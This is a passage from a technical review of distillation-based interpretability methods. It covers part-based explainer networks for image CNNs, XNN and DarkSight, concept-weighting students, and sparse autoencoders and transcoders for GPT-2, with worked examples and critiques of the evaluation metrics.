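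The formula relies on the assumption that a shape repeated across an object is probably a texture, while a shape that occurs once is probably a part. It doesn't specify parts such as heads or wings, so people name them afterwards by looking at what each filter responds to. In one student network for birds, Zhang and colleagues assigned 58 filters to the head, 167 to the neck and 243 to the torso. A separate method, such as the additive explainer of Chen and colleagues, can then divide a prediction's score among the named parts.

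### Results for birds and other animals

The teachers used the AlexNet, VGG-M, VGG-S and VGG-16 architectures. The pictures came from two datasets where people had marked the animals' parts. CUB200-2011 has about 11,800 photographs of 200 bird species, which Zhang and colleagues merged into one category, "bird". Pascal-Part has pictures of birds, cats, cows, dogs, horses and sheep. Across these seven categories, 28 teachers each learned to tell one kind of animal from everything else. Three more learned to tell the six Pascal-Part animals apart.

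Zhang and colleagues used location instability to check whether a filter keeps to one part. In each picture, they measured the distance from the filter's strongest response to a landmark that people had marked, such as the head, as a fraction of the picture's diagonal. The instability is the standard deviation of this distance across pictures, averaged over filters and landmarks. If a filter's peak lies 0.10 from the head in half of the pictures and 0.12 in the other half, its instability for that landmark is 0.01. If the two distances are 0.05 and 0.35, the instability is 0.15, about the same as for the teachers' own filters.

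The table compares the teacher's top convolutional layer with the second layer of the student's interpretable track. The student's errors are those the teacher makes when it receives the rebuilt features. The rows marked "one animal" are averages over the six Pascal-Part categories.

| Task and teacher | Instability, teacher | Instability, student | Error, teacher | Error, student | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
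| CUB birds, AlexNet | 0.1502 | 0.0906 | 4.41% | 10.98% | 0.58 |
| CUB birds, VGG-M | 0.1476 | 0.0815 | 2.66% | 6.84% | 0.86 |
| CUB birds, VGG-S | 0.1481 | 0.0704 | 2.76% | 8.53% | 0.95 |
| CUB birds, VGG-16 | 0.1373 | 0.0490 | 1.09% | 6.04% | 0.96 |
| One animal, AlexNet | 0.140 | 0.096 | 4.60% | 8.20% | 0.71 |
| One animal, VGG-M | 0.141 | 0.097 | 3.18% | 8.58% | 0.81 |
| One animal, VGG-S | 0.139 | 0.094 | 2.26% | 10.97% | 0.90 |
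| One animal, VGG-16 | 0.139 | 0.090 | 1.34% | 6.12% | 0.87 |
| Six animals, VGG-M | 0.135 | 0.097 | 6.12% | 6.62% | 0.90 |
| Six animals, VGG-S | 0.138 | 0.107 | 5.95% | 6.97% | 0.93 |
| Six animals, VGG-16 | 0.128 | 0.109 | 2.03% | 2.17% | 0.86 |

(The p values follow the paper's appendix, which lists them animal by animal. The main text has the two Pascal-Part columns the wrong way round.)

Zhang and colleagues say in their summary that the student had only 35.7% to 68.8% of the teacher's instability. That range is for single-category teachers. With six animals, it was 72% to 85%.

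Errors followed the opposite pattern, rising by at most about one percentage point with six animals but by 3.6 to 8.7 points elsewhere. For VGG-16 on the CUB birds, where instability fell the most, the rebuilt features produced more than five times as many errors as the originals. The teacher must therefore have changed its answer on at least 4.95% of the pictures. Errors rose least for VGG-16 with six animals, where instability also improved least. So the student never had both very consistent filters and nearly perfect reconstruction.

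The student's design doesn't seem to limit its accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues trained it on the classification task and dropped the reconstruction loss, the student for VGG-16 had an error of 0.90% on the CUB birds, slightly below the teacher's. They don't count that version as an explanation, because it learned from the labels rather than the teacher.

### What the mixing weight measures

In an extended abstract with the same title, Zhang, Yang and Wu (2019) take a p of 0.9579 for VGG-16 on the CUB birds to mean that object parts can represent about 96% of the teacher's feature information. But p measures a share of activation strength rather than information. Suppose parts make up 96% of the activation in the bird network's code, and colour the other 4%. The decoder can still give the colour features large weights, and the network may need them to tell a cardinal from a blue jay.

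Training also pushes p upwards through both the −log p term and the filter loss, which Zhang and colleagues apply to a mixture of the two tracks in the second interpretable layer. They don't report a more direct test, which would be to set p to 1 after training, so that the ordinary track contributes nothing, and count the teacher's errors.

The ordinary track has a convolutional layer that reads the same input as the teacher's top layer, so it could in principle learn to do the same job. Zhang, Yang and Wu included this track to reduce the risk of mistaking textures for parts. However, textures can also pass through the interpretable track. A filter that detects red plumage responds all over a cardinal, but the mask keeps only the area around its strongest response. The masked map looks like the output of a part detector, but it still gives the decoder the information that the bird is red.

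The filter loss discourages such widespread responses but does not eliminate them. In *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) measured how much of the filters' activation fell inside the mask, using interpretable CNNs based on VGG-16 and the Pascal-Part animals. The share was 57% with the filter loss and 37% without it. These networks are not explainers, but they use the same filter loss and a similar mask.

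### Where the improvement comes from

The same paper includes controls that the work on explainers lacks, such as a comparison of interpretable CNNs with networks that have one more ordinary convolutional layer. For VGG-16 on the CUB birds, the extra layer lowered location instability from 0.137 to 0.097, and the interpretable version lowered it to 0.076. Across the four networks, the ordinary layer alone achieved 40% to 66% of the improvement on the CUB birds, and 8% to 33% on Pascal-Part. An explainer also has one more convolutional layer than the part of the teacher it is compared with, so some of its advantage may come from depth.

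Another control, which keeps the mask but removes the filter loss, made almost no difference in the top layer on Pascal-Part. VGG-16's instability was 0.094 without the loss and 0.096 with it, and the gap for the other three networks was 0.002 or less. The filter loss had a larger effect in the lower of the two interpretable layers, where VGG-16's instability was 0.139 in its ordinary form, 0.134 with the mask alone and 0.126 with both. Location instability depends only on the position of a map's peak, which the mask never moves. The mask must therefore improve the top layer indirectly, by changing what the filters learn or what the lower layer passes on to them.

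The instability measure and the training method both treat a filter's strongest response as the location of its part, but this doesn't guarantee a good score. A filter that responds to the crest in one picture and the tail in the next has a single peak each time, so it can match a template perfectly and still have high instability. The drop in instability from 0.1373 to 0.0490 is therefore evidence that the filters respond at more consistent places on the bird.

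A good score is weaker evidence that those places are parts of the bird. If cardinals always sit on a feeder, a filter that detects the feeder will respond at a steady distance from the head and score well. Cropping the pictures to the animal, as Zhang and colleagues did, removes some of this background. The measure also uses only the 100 pictures that activate a filter most strongly, so it doesn't show what the filter does in the rest. The measure fails on flexible animals, too. Zhang, Wang and colleagues note that a snake's head and tail can't serve as landmarks, because the distance between them changes as the snake moves. They call the evaluation of filters an open problem.

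Other tests compare the filters with annotated parts more directly. Zhang, Wu and Zhu counted a filter as matching a part in a picture if the region it responded to overlapped the annotated part by more than 20% of their combined area. By this measure, the average score for VGG-16 on Pascal-Part rose from 0.495 to 0.770 in the interpretable CNN. This supports the idea that the filter loss and the mask favour parts, though again in a retrained network. *Comprehensible Convolutional Neural Networks via Guided Concept Learning* (2021) compared filters with the head, torso, legs and tail of birds, and found that more filters kept to one part in its own model than in rival models. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (2022) also tested whether a detector stayed on the same part after a slight change to the picture.

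Shen and colleagues, including Quanshi Zhang, the first author of the explainer paper, later wrote that filters trained with the original loss could represent only parts in "ball-like areas", and that the original measures assess only such parts. This limit arises because each template favours a compact patch around a single cell. A long tail or the outline of a wing doesn't fit that shape.

### What the reconstruction shows

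The student's first interpretable layer starts with the weights of the teacher's top convolutional layer, and its decoder starts with copies of the teacher's fc6 and fc7 weights. Only the second interpretable layer and the ordinary track start from random weights. If the encoder reproduced the teacher's pooled features at the start of training, the decoder would therefore reproduce the fc6 and fc7 outputs exactly. This makes a low reconstruction error easier to reach than it would be from random weights, so the decoder's success doesn't show that parts alone are a natural basis for the teacher's later computation.

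The teacher, VGG-16, classified six animals with an error of 2.17% using the student's rebuilt features, against 2.03% using its own, so the student cannot have discarded most of the information needed to tell them apart. The student must also match two whole layers of hidden features, which is stricter than matching the teacher's outputs, although two networks can produce similar features in different ways.

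The result therefore shows that the two tracks together keep most of the information for that task, but not that the teacher works with parts. Many encoders could rebuild fc7 equally well, just as many linear students could fit the same synthetic cardinals. The filter loss and the mask determine which encoder training produces. A student trained to favour textures might rebuild the features just as well and explain the same network differently. To test whether the teacher uses a crest that the student has identified, one could remove the crest from the picture and check whether the teacher's score changes as the student's crest filter predicts. Zhang and colleagues don't report such an experiment.

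They also left out residual networks, in which skip connections carry features past one or more layers and add them to later ones. This mixes features from several layers in a single feature map, making it harder to interpret. Shen and colleagues later reported that an interpretable version of one such network, ResNet-18, reached 97.12% accuracy on the CUB birds, compared with 99.81% for the ordinary version. The filter loss can therefore train a residual network, but this doesn't establish whether a separate student could explain one that stays unchanged.

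## Can a network's prediction be rebuilt from a few concepts?

A dictionary can explain what makes an animal a bird by naming its feathers, wings and beak. Zhang and colleagues' explainer has hundreds of filters, too many for an explanation that short. In *Embedding Deep Networks into Visual Explanations*, Qi, Khorram and Li (2017) trained a student, the Explanation Neural Network (XNN), that compresses one layer of the teacher into about five numbers and rebuilds the teacher's score for one class from them. They presented an early version at a workshop in 2017 and published the journal article in 2021.

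### Three losses

Suppose one layer of the bird network produces 4,096 numbers, Z. The student's encoder E turns them into five features, whose weighted sum, v₁E₁ + … + v₅E₅, should equal the teacher's logit ŷ for "cardinal". Each product vᵢEᵢ is one feature's contribution to the score. Each class has its own XNN because a single student for 200 species would need more features than a person could keep track of.

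The loss has three terms:

L = (1/M) Σᵢ (v·E(Zᵢ) − ŷᵢ)² + (β/S) Σₖ log(1 + q·Qₖ) + (η/n(n−1)) Σ cos²(Eₗ, Eₘ)

M is the number of training images, S is the size of the layer (here 4,096) and n is the number of features. The constants β, η and q are settings.

The first term measures fidelity, which Qi and colleagues call faithfulness. If it is the only term, the encoder can compute the logit and store it as E₁, with v₁ set to 1 and the other weights set to zero. The fit is perfect, but the explanation is useless because it amounts to "this is a cardinal because its cardinal score is high". When Qi and colleagues trained a student with three features on this term alone, two of the features came out nearly identical.

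The second term prevents this by making a decoder rebuild Z from the five features, which it can't do from the logit alone. Qₖ is the mean squared error for the k-th number in the layer. Five features can't rebuild all 4,096 numbers, and much of the layer has nothing to do with cardinals, so the logarithm favors rebuilding some numbers well and leaving larger errors on the rest. Suppose the squared errors on two numbers could be either 2 and 2 or 0 and 4. An ordinary squared loss is 4 either way. With q = 10, the log penalty is 2 · log 21 = 6.1 for the even split and log 41 = 3.7 for the uneven one.

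The third term, the pull-away term, keeps the features distinct. It sums a penalty over every pair of different features, based on the squared cosine of the angle between their vectors of values across the training images.

These losses still allow a partial collapse. Suppose one feature, a, tracks the crest and another, b, tracks the plumage. They are equally strong, their cosine is zero, and the logit is a + b. If a + b and a − b replace them as the two features, the cosine is still zero, and the decoder can recover a and b by adding and subtracting, so it rebuilds the layer just as well. The logit now gives the first feature a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0, which makes the first feature a copy of the logit. All three losses are unchanged, as long as features can take negative values.

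### Naming the features of a goldfinch

For a photograph of a European goldfinch, two features mattered most, with contributions of 63.1 and 15.2. To see what they represented, Qi and colleagues used ExcitationBP, which traces a unit's activation back through the network to the pixels and draws a heatmap. The first feature's heatmap covered the yellow feathers, and the second's covered the forehead. A person could then name the features "golden feather" and "red forehead" and read the result as "a goldfinch because of its golden feathers and, to a lesser extent, its red forehead".

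The student learned no names for its concepts, so the names are a viewer's interpretation. A heatmap can highlight the forehead, but it doesn't show whether the concept depends on the forehead's colour, shape or texture. To test whether "red" belongs in the name, one would have to recolour the forehead and see whether the teacher's score changes.

In *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018) measured how many features an explanation typically needs by finding, for each picture, the smallest set that made up at least 90% of the positive contributions. Across 12 bird species, the average size of this set ranged from 1.2 to 2.9 of the five features. The northern fulmar had the lowest average. Its 60 pictures needed 73 features in total, so a single feature was enough for at least 47 of them. The fulmar may have one distinctive trait, but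 a partial collapse would give the same count.

### How well five features fit

In their main experiment, Qi and colleagues explained VGG19, a standard image network, fine-tuned on the 200 bird species of CUB-200-2011. For each species, the student trained on 50 pictures of that species and 8,000 of others, with extra weight on the 50. The test set had 8 to 10 pictures of the species and 2,000 of others. They settled on five features because additional ones tended to get a weight of zero.

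They compared XNN with four other students. The plain network has no reconstruction loss. The stacked autoencoder has the fidelity loss and a reconstruction loss without the log penalty, while the classic autoencoder has only the reconstruction loss. Lasso is a linear method that sets most weights to zero, so its output is a weighted sum of a few of the layer's 4,096 numbers.

| Student | Mean error in the logit | Teacher's answer unchanged | Heatmap overlap | Bird parts per feature |
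|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNN | 0.17 | 99.99% | 0.66 | 7.2 |
| Plain network | 0.13 | 100.0% | 0.98 | 11.4 |
| Stacked autoencoder | 0.20 | 99.98% | 0.88 | 9.0 |
| Classic autoencoder | 4.00 | 69.28% | 0.63 | 8.4 |
| Lasso | 3.79 | 71.53% | 1.21 | 8.2 |

(All figures are averages over the 200 species, with fidelity measured on test pictures. Lower is better except in the third column.)

Since the logits mostly lie between 0 and 50, an error of 0.17 is small. The third column comes from swapping the student's logit into the teacher's list of 200 and checking whether the top class changes. A high result on this test is easier to get than it looks, because on a picture of another species the swap changes the top class only if the student's logit exceeds the highest one. A student that always returned a very low logit would leave the top class unchanged on the 2,000 pictures of other species and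 change it on about ten, for a result of 99.5%. XNN's 99.99% is still better, since it allows only about one changed answer for every five species.

On 30 of the species, Lasso's error was 3.70 when it used 8 numbers from the layer and still 1.03 when it used 232. The evidence for a species is therefore spread over many units, and XNN needs a nonlinear encoder to combine it into five features. The encoder has hidden layers of 800 and 100 units, with about 3.4 million weights for each species. A person can check the weighted sum at the end of the student, but not the computation that produces the five features.

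Fidelity also depends on which layer the student is attached to. When Qi and colleagues attached it to convolutional layers instead, the test error was 4.0 at the last pooling layer and 10.9 at the first. They concluded that XNN no longer explains the teacher if it loses fidelity. The five features therefore describe the evidence present near the network's output, not how the network computes that evidence from pixels.

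### Distinct features and single parts

The heatmap overlap in the table is Qi and colleagues' measure of orthogonality, calculated from the correlations between the heatmaps of different features. It is 0 if none are correlated and about 2.8 if all five are identical. XNN's 0.66 would result if every pair had a correlation of about 0.4, against 0.5 for the plain network. The pull-away term acts on the features' values, not their heatmaps, so two features can vary independently and still highlight the same part of the bird.

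The last column measures locality. People had marked 15 parts on each bird, and Qi and colleagues added the background as a sixteenth category. They then computed the entropy of each feature's heatmap over these 16 categories, which measures how evenly the heatmap is spread. Raising e to that entropy gives roughly the number of parts the feature covers. A feature that covers only the crest would score 1. XNN's features average about 7, while a single heatmap for the whole class score covers 13.

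Seven parts seems like too many for one concept, and *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), the research group's retrospective, reports that this measure drew the most criticism from reviewers. Six of the 15 marked parts are close together on the head, so a slightly blurred heatmap of the beak also covers the eyes and the forehead. The layer's own units also average 7.2 parts, which suggests that the student has separated the parts about as far as the layer and this measure allow.

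The measure was even less useful for rooms. Qi and colleagues repeated the experiment on ten kinds of room from the Places365 dataset, where XNN matched the teacher's prediction on 94.79% of test pictures. All the methods had between 15 and 16 objects per feature. A bed can have labels such as blanket, pillow and sheet, so a feature that highlights only beds still gets a poor score.

In the heatmaps, one feature for "kitchen" covered cupboards and kitchenware, and another covered only the lamps. For "bedroom", one feature covered the bed and another the corners of picture frames and windows. Qi and colleagues hadn't expected lamps or rectangles, and probably wouldn't have included them in a list of concepts written in advance.

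They also tested whether the highlighted pixels were enough for the teacher. They kept the 1,000 pixels that the features' heatmaps marked most strongly, filled in the rest with an inpainting algorithm, and gave the result to the teacher. Its accuracy was 83.0%, compared with 88.0% on the original pictures. But the single heatmap for the class score did almost as well, at 82.6%. The test supports the choice of pixels and leaves open whether the teacher divides them up as the five features do. (Separate heatmaps did help people more than a single one in a user study.)

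A single feature can merge traits that people would consider separate. Male downy woodpeckers have a red spot on the head and females don't. One feature highlighted the spot on males and the stripes of the head and body on females. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* attributes this to the losses. Suppose half of a species' pictures show trait A, the other half show trait B, and either trait is enough to identify the species. A feature for "A or B" then predicts the score perfectly and overlaps with no other feature, so neither the fidelity loss nor the pull-away term favours splitting it. The research group found such merging in many of its experiments. It knew of no loss that would reliably make each feature represent one concept, because nobody had a good automatic measure of what people count as one concept.

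### A map of the teacher's answers

In *Interpreting Deep Classifiers by Visual Distillation of Dark Knowledge*, Xu, Park and colleagues (2018) compressed further than XNN, to two numbers per picture, which serve as coordinates on a map. They also covered all the classes at once. "Dark knowledge" is the information in the teacher's probabilities for the wrong classes.

Their method, DarkSight, gives every picture i a point yᵢ on the map. The student sees only the point, and has to recover the teacher's full list of probabilities from it:

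P(k|y) = πₖ · t(y; μₖ, Σₖ) / Σⱼ πⱼ · t(y; μⱼ, Σⱼ)

The student is a naive Bayes classifier. Each class k has a share πₖ and a bell-shaped density t on the map, centred at μₖ, with width and tilt set by Σₖ. Near the centre of the cardinal density, the student gives cardinal a high probability. On the side facing the tanager density, it also gives tanager some probability. Training adjusts the densities and the points at the same time to minimise the average of KL(teacher ‖ student) and KL(student ‖ teacher), so the cardinal picture ends up where the student can best reproduce the teacher's probabilities for it.

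On 10,000 pictures from each dataset, the top class chosen by DarkSight's student matched the teacher's for 99.9% of pictures in MNIST, 99.7% in CIFAR-10 and 99.9% in CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. These figures are less impressive than XNN's because DarkSight has no encoder. It fits two free coordinates to the teacher's answer for each picture and measures agreement on the same pictures. The result shows that two dimensions are enough to represent those answers, but it doesn't test whether the student can predict the teacher's answer to a new picture.

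DarkSight's map shows the teacher's uncertainty faithfully. Xu and colleagues compared it with t-SNE, a popular way of drawing high-dimensional data that tries to keep similar items together. On CIFAR-10, the teacher's predictions were split between "plane" and "bird" for 38 pictures in one region of the map. DarkSight spread these pictures along a curve between the two clusters that followed the changing probabilities, while t-SNE packed them into a small area where an analyst would easily miss them. However, t-SNE was better at keeping each picture's closest neighbours similar.

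Isolated points can also be a sign that a prediction may be unreliable. Suppose the teacher gives one picture 0.95 for "cat" and 0.03 for "dog", and another 0.95 for "cat" and 0.03 for "airplane". If the remaining probabilities match too, both predictions have the same entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty. But few pictures share the second pattern, so the second picture tends to land in an empty part of the map. When Xu and colleagues let the classifier decline to answer on such pictures, its accuracy on the rest generally improved more than when they used the other two-dimensional maps to choose which pictures to skip.

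A picture's best position depends only on the teacher's probabilities for it, so the map contains no information about crests or plumage. People have to identify such features by looking at the pictures. On the MNIST map, two neighbouring 2s that the teacher had misclassified as 7s both had a long top stroke and no curl at the bottom. Those features could plausibly explain the mistake, but this is a guess based on two digits.

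### Concepts chosen in advance

Instead of naming features after training, one can start with concepts that already have names. In 2019, Chen, Chen and colleagues, in *Explaining Neural Networks Semantically and Quantitatively*, wrote the teacher's score as a sum over such concepts:

ŷ ≈ α₁(x)·y₁ + … + αₙ(x)·yₙ + b

Here yᵢ is the detection score for concept i, such as the head, and αᵢ(x) is its weight. A separate network, a 152-layer ResNet, computes new weights for each picture x, so the wing can count for more in a flying bird than in a standing one. For one bird, the method attributed 47.4% of the score to the torso, 17.8% to the head and 7.1% to the wing. The rest went to the legs and to filters that covered two parts at once.

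Because the weights can change with every picture, many explanations fit equally well. Suppose the teacher's score for the cardinal is 12, and the detection scores are 4 for the crest, 2 for the wing and 2 for the tail. Weights of 1, 2 and 2 give each part a contribution of 4, while weights of 3, 0 and 0 give the crest all 12. Both sets of weights reproduce the score exactly. Chen and colleagues found that a student trained only to match the score tends to produce the second kind of explanation, which credits very few concepts. They call this biased interpretation.

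To address this, they add a prior loss that pulls the weights α towards a rough estimate w. When the concepts are filters inside the teacher, wᵢ is the average gradient of the teacher's score with respect to filter i, which measures how much the score would rise if the filter responded slightly more. The loss is the cross-entropy between α and w after each is scaled to sum to 1. It is multiplied by β/√t in epoch t (the t-th pass through the training data), so it dominates early on and then fades, letting the student improve its fit.

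In the first experiment, the concepts were the 256 or 512 filters in the top convolutional layer of interpretable CNNs, and people sorted these filters by object part. These CNNs, which served as the teachers, had already been trained with the filter loss. The method has no ready-made concepts for an ordinary network. In the second experiment, a single network learned 40 face attributes, and the student explained one, such as "young", using the other 39.

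Chen and colleagues checked the contributions against the teacher. For dogs, they switched off all the filters for one part at a time, recorded how much the teacher's score changed, and scaled the changes to add up to the score. The average error in the contributions, as a fraction of the score, was 0.164 without the prior loss, 0.100 with β = 10 and 0.089 with β = 25. Because this test intervenes in the teacher, it tests faithfulness more directly than anything in the XNN experiments. But it favours the prior, because switching off a filter changes the score by roughly its gradient times its activation, which is what w estimates. Chen and colleagues don't report how well w would do without a student, so it's unclear how much the distillation adds.

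| Explained by | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Object parts, AlexNet | 93.9% | 92.6% |
| Object parts, VGG-M | 94.2% | 93.6% |
| Object parts, VGG-S | 95.5% | 95.4% |
| Object parts, VGG-16 | 95.4% | 95.6% |
| Other face attributes, average of four | 90.2% | 87.4% |

Chen and colleagues treat the gap between the two scores as the part of the teacher that the concepts can't express. The gap was largest for "attractive", where accuracy fell from 81.5% to 76.8%. However, a small gap doesn't prove that the concepts are sufficient. If the bird network relies partly on the feeder and no concept covers feeders, the weighting network can detect the feeder and raise the weight of the crest. The total then matches the bird network's output, but the explanation wrongly attributes the feeder's effect to the crest.

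### Keeping the weights in check

Haselhoff, Kronenberger and colleagues similarly objected in *Towards Black-Box Explainability with Gaussian Discriminant Knowledge Distillation* (2021) that the prior constrains the weights only at the start of training, after which the weights can change freely. Their own student model keeps the constraint throughout training.

The teacher was a person detector, and the concepts were the torso, hand, foot, leg, arm and head. A separate network, trained on about 108,000 cropped images, gives each concept a logit zⱼ. Haselhoff and colleagues then fitted two Gaussian curves per concept, one to its logits in images of people and one to its logits in other images. If the concepts are independent within each class, the log-odds of a person are a sum with one term per concept:

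contributionⱼ = log [p(zⱼ | person) / p(zⱼ | no person)]

The sum also includes a constant for how common images of people are. Suppose the torso's logits have a mean of 8 in images of people and −4 in other images, with a standard deviation of 5 in both. A logit of 6 then contributes (10² − 2²)/50 = 1.9 in favour of a person, and a logit of −8 contributes −4.8.

So far the teacher plays no part in this, so it can't be an explanation of the teacher. An encoder therefore looks at each image and shifts the means and widths of the curves until the student's answer approaches the teacher's. The loss charges for every shift:

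L = KL(student ‖ teacher) + λ · KL(shifted curves ‖ original curves)

If λ is very large, the teacher has no influence on the student, but if λ is zero, the student can match the teacher without preserving the meaning of the concept logits. Haselhoff and colleagues used 0.1. The size of the shift also shows how far the student had to depart from the data to agree with the teacher.

The correlation between the student's confidence and the teacher's was 0.81, up from 0.69 with the fixed curves. The encoder's shifts were small for most concepts and large for feet and legs. In images of people, the logits for feet formed two clusters, near −9 and 10, so a single Gaussian had its mean at about −2, where there were few examples. The encoder moved the mean towards the cluster that suited each image. At least some of the improvement therefore comes from correcting a poor description of feet, and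 is little help in explaining how the detector works.

### Learned or named concepts

A correlation of 0.81 means the student accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in the teacher's confidence. The rest may come from errors in the concept network, the student's simple form, or features the detector uses other than the six listed body parts, such as clothing or the background. XNN matches its teacher much more closely, with an error of 0.17 on logits of up to 50. However, the two teachers do different jobs, and XNN has access to its teacher's hidden layer, while Haselhoff and colleagues' student gets only its teacher's outputs.

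The main argument for learned concepts is their good fit. They can also reveal something nobody thought to list, such as the lamps in the kitchens. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* adds that people and networks may not reason alike, so an explanation in human concepts could mislead. If the bird network relies on the feeder, an XNN feature may well highlight the feeder, and the user will see it. But the feature could also stand for "feeder or crest", as with the woodpeckers, and a user who looked only at pictures without feeders would name it "crest".

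Readers know what a named concept such as "crest" is supposed to mean, and researchers can measure how well its detector works before using it. Named concepts are therefore better for answering a specific question, such as whether the crest matters at all, especially when researchers can switch the concept off inside the teacher, as Chen and colleagues did. They are a poor way to find out what else the teacher uses, because a flexible student will distribute a missing concept's effect among the concepts it has.

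Hamidi-Haines and colleagues tried to get the benefits of both by learning the features first and asking people to name them afterwards. For each of 12 bird species, five annotators looked at heatmaps of the important features and sorted them into groups they found meaningful. The groups didn't have to match the features, so an annotator could separate the woodpecker's red spots from its stripes even if both came from the same feature. The annotators found recognisable concepts in a large share of the heatmaps and agreed with one another to a significant degree. They could also leave a heatmap unnamed, and the explanation then lists it as "other".

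## How are parts of a language model replaced by sparse, readable copies?

Qi and colleagues summarised the evidence for one bird species in five features, but a language model selects each next word from tens of thousands of options. A readable copy of one of its layers therefore needs thousands of features. To keep explanations short, researchers train the copy so that only a small share of its features are active for any one word.

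### Inside a transformer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, the vector has 768 numbers. Each layer adds something to this vector instead of replacing it, and the running total is the residual stream. If x is the vector entering a layer, the layer does two things:

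x′ = x + Attention(x, earlier tokens)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. In "The red bird with the crest is a northern", it can carry information about "red" and "crest" to the last token. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to get the values of the MLP's neurons, and multiplies those values by another matrix. After the last layer, the model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary as the dot product of the residual stream and that token's unembedding vector.

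Many of these neurons, like the filters of an image network, are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated concepts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives one likely reason as superposition, in which a model that has to represent more concepts than it has neurons spreads each concept over many of them.

For example, suppose two neurons have to represent three concepts, with activations of (1, 0) for birds, (0, 1) for taxes and (0.7, 0.7) for poetry. The first neuron responds to both birds and poetry. If both neurons have an activation of 0.7, the text could be about poetry, or about both birds and taxes. Few texts combine birds and taxes, so poetry is the better guess.

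### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder has a similar preference for few concepts built into its loss. It takes the activations a at one point in the model, encodes them as a list of features z, and rebuilds them as a weighted sum of feature vectors dᵢ:

z = ReLU(W·a + b)

â = Σᵢ zᵢ·dᵢ + c

L = ‖a − â‖² + φ · Σᵢ zᵢ

W, b, c and the vectors dᵢ are learned. The first term of the loss is the usual reconstruction loss, and the second penalises the total activation, with weight φ. If the dᵢ are the three vectors above, the autoencoder can rebuild (0.7, 0.7) perfectly from the poetry feature alone or from birds and taxes together. The penalty is φ for poetry alone and 1.4φ for birds and taxes, so training favours poetry.

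In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) used autoencoders with 46,080 features to reconstruct 768 numbers from GPT-2 small. A code this long could copy its input, so the sparsity penalty, rather than a short code, pushes the autoencoder to find regularities.

A low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that the features matter to the model. The loss gives more weight to a large activation that later layers ignore than to a small one that determines the next word. With enough features, an autoencoder could assign a separate feature to every data point. Braun and colleagues therefore argued that these autoencoders may learn more about the structure of the dataset than about the network's computation.

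### Distilling the output distribution

Their solution was to use distillation. They put the rebuilt activations â in place of the originals, let the rest of GPT-2 run as usual, and compared its probabilities for the next token, ŷ, with the original probabilities, y:

L = KL(ŷ, y) + φ · Σᵢ zᵢ

The teacher is GPT-2, and the student is GPT-2 with an autoencoder inserted at one layer. Training changes only the autoencoder's weights. The autoencoder no longer has to rebuild the layer's activations accurately, as long as the later layers produce the same probabilities as the teacher from its output.

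This creates a new problem, because the later layers may reach the same probabilities by a different route. Braun and colleagues therefore also tested a version with a third term, which compares the activations in all later layers with the originals:

L = KL(ŷ, y) + φ · Σᵢ zᵢ + β/(N − l) · Σₖ ‖â⁽ᵏ⁾ − a⁽ᵏ⁾‖²

N is the number of layers, l is the layer with the autoencoder, and k indexes the layers after l. The student here learns from the teacher's outputs and hidden features, like the student of Romero and colleagues.

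The table compares three autoencoders for layer 6 of GPT-2 small. The last column shows how much the model's next-token prediction error, measured by cross-entropy, rose from its original 3.139.

| Trained to match | Active features per token | Features in use | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at layer 6 | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output probabilities | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
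| Output probabilities and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

End-to-end training, as Braun and colleagues call it, thus needed about half as many active features or fewer for similar fidelity, but it took 2 to 3.5 times as long. Many of the ordinary autoencoder's features must have been helping to rebuild details that hardly affect GPT-2's predictions.

The version trained only on output probabilities was less convincing as an explanation because its activations in later layers were much further from the originals than the ordinary autoencoder's, and its features changed when training started from a different random seed. Training it to match the later activations as well reduced the errors in those layers almost to the ordinary autoencoder's level, but required about nine more active features per token.

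### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the model, but not how an MLP turns one set of activations into the next. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give the example of a feature for Polish surnames before an MLP and another feature after it. An experiment on one sentence might show that the surname feature activates the later one, but not whether English surnames would do the same or whether Polish surnames always do. Answering those questions with sparse autoencoders means tracing the effect through a huge number of neurons, and the result can differ for every input.

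A transcoder avoids this by imitating the MLP itself. It has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but its target is the MLP's output for the same input x:

z = ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec·z + b_dec

L = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ · Σᵢ zᵢ

This is distillation applied to one layer, with the MLP as the teacher. Each feature has an encoder vector (a row of W_enc), which determines when it activates, and a decoder vector (a column of W_dec), which determines what it adds to the residual stream.

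Take a residual stream of only three numbers, and suppose it is x = (2, 1, 0.5) at the end of "The red bird with the crest is a northern". A feature for red birds has the encoder vector (1, 0, 2), a bias of −1 and the decoder vector (0.5, 1, −1). Its activation is

z = 1·2 + 0·1 + 2·0.5 − 1 = 2

so it adds 2 · (0.5, 1, −1) = (1, 2, −2) to the residual stream. If the unembedding vector for "cardinal" is (1, 1, 0.5), the feature's direct contribution to the logit is the dot product of the two, 1 + 2 − 1 = 2. If the vector for "jay" is (0, −0.5, 0), the feature lowers that logit by 1. The gap between the two logits grows by 3, which multiplies the odds of "cardinal" against "jay" by e³, or about 20. (This leaves out the normalisation that most transformers apply before the final step, and any effects through later layers.)

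The same calculation works between features. A later feature with the encoder vector (2, 0.5, 0) receives

2 · [(0.5, 1, −1) · (2, 0.5, 0)] = 2 · 1.5 = 3

The 1.5 depends only on the transcoders' weights, so it is the same for every text. The 2 is the earlier feature's activation in this sentence. In another sentence, where the activation is 0.4, the contribution is 0.6. Dunefsky and colleagues can therefore separate how strongly two features are connected in general from how much that connection contributes in a particular sentence.

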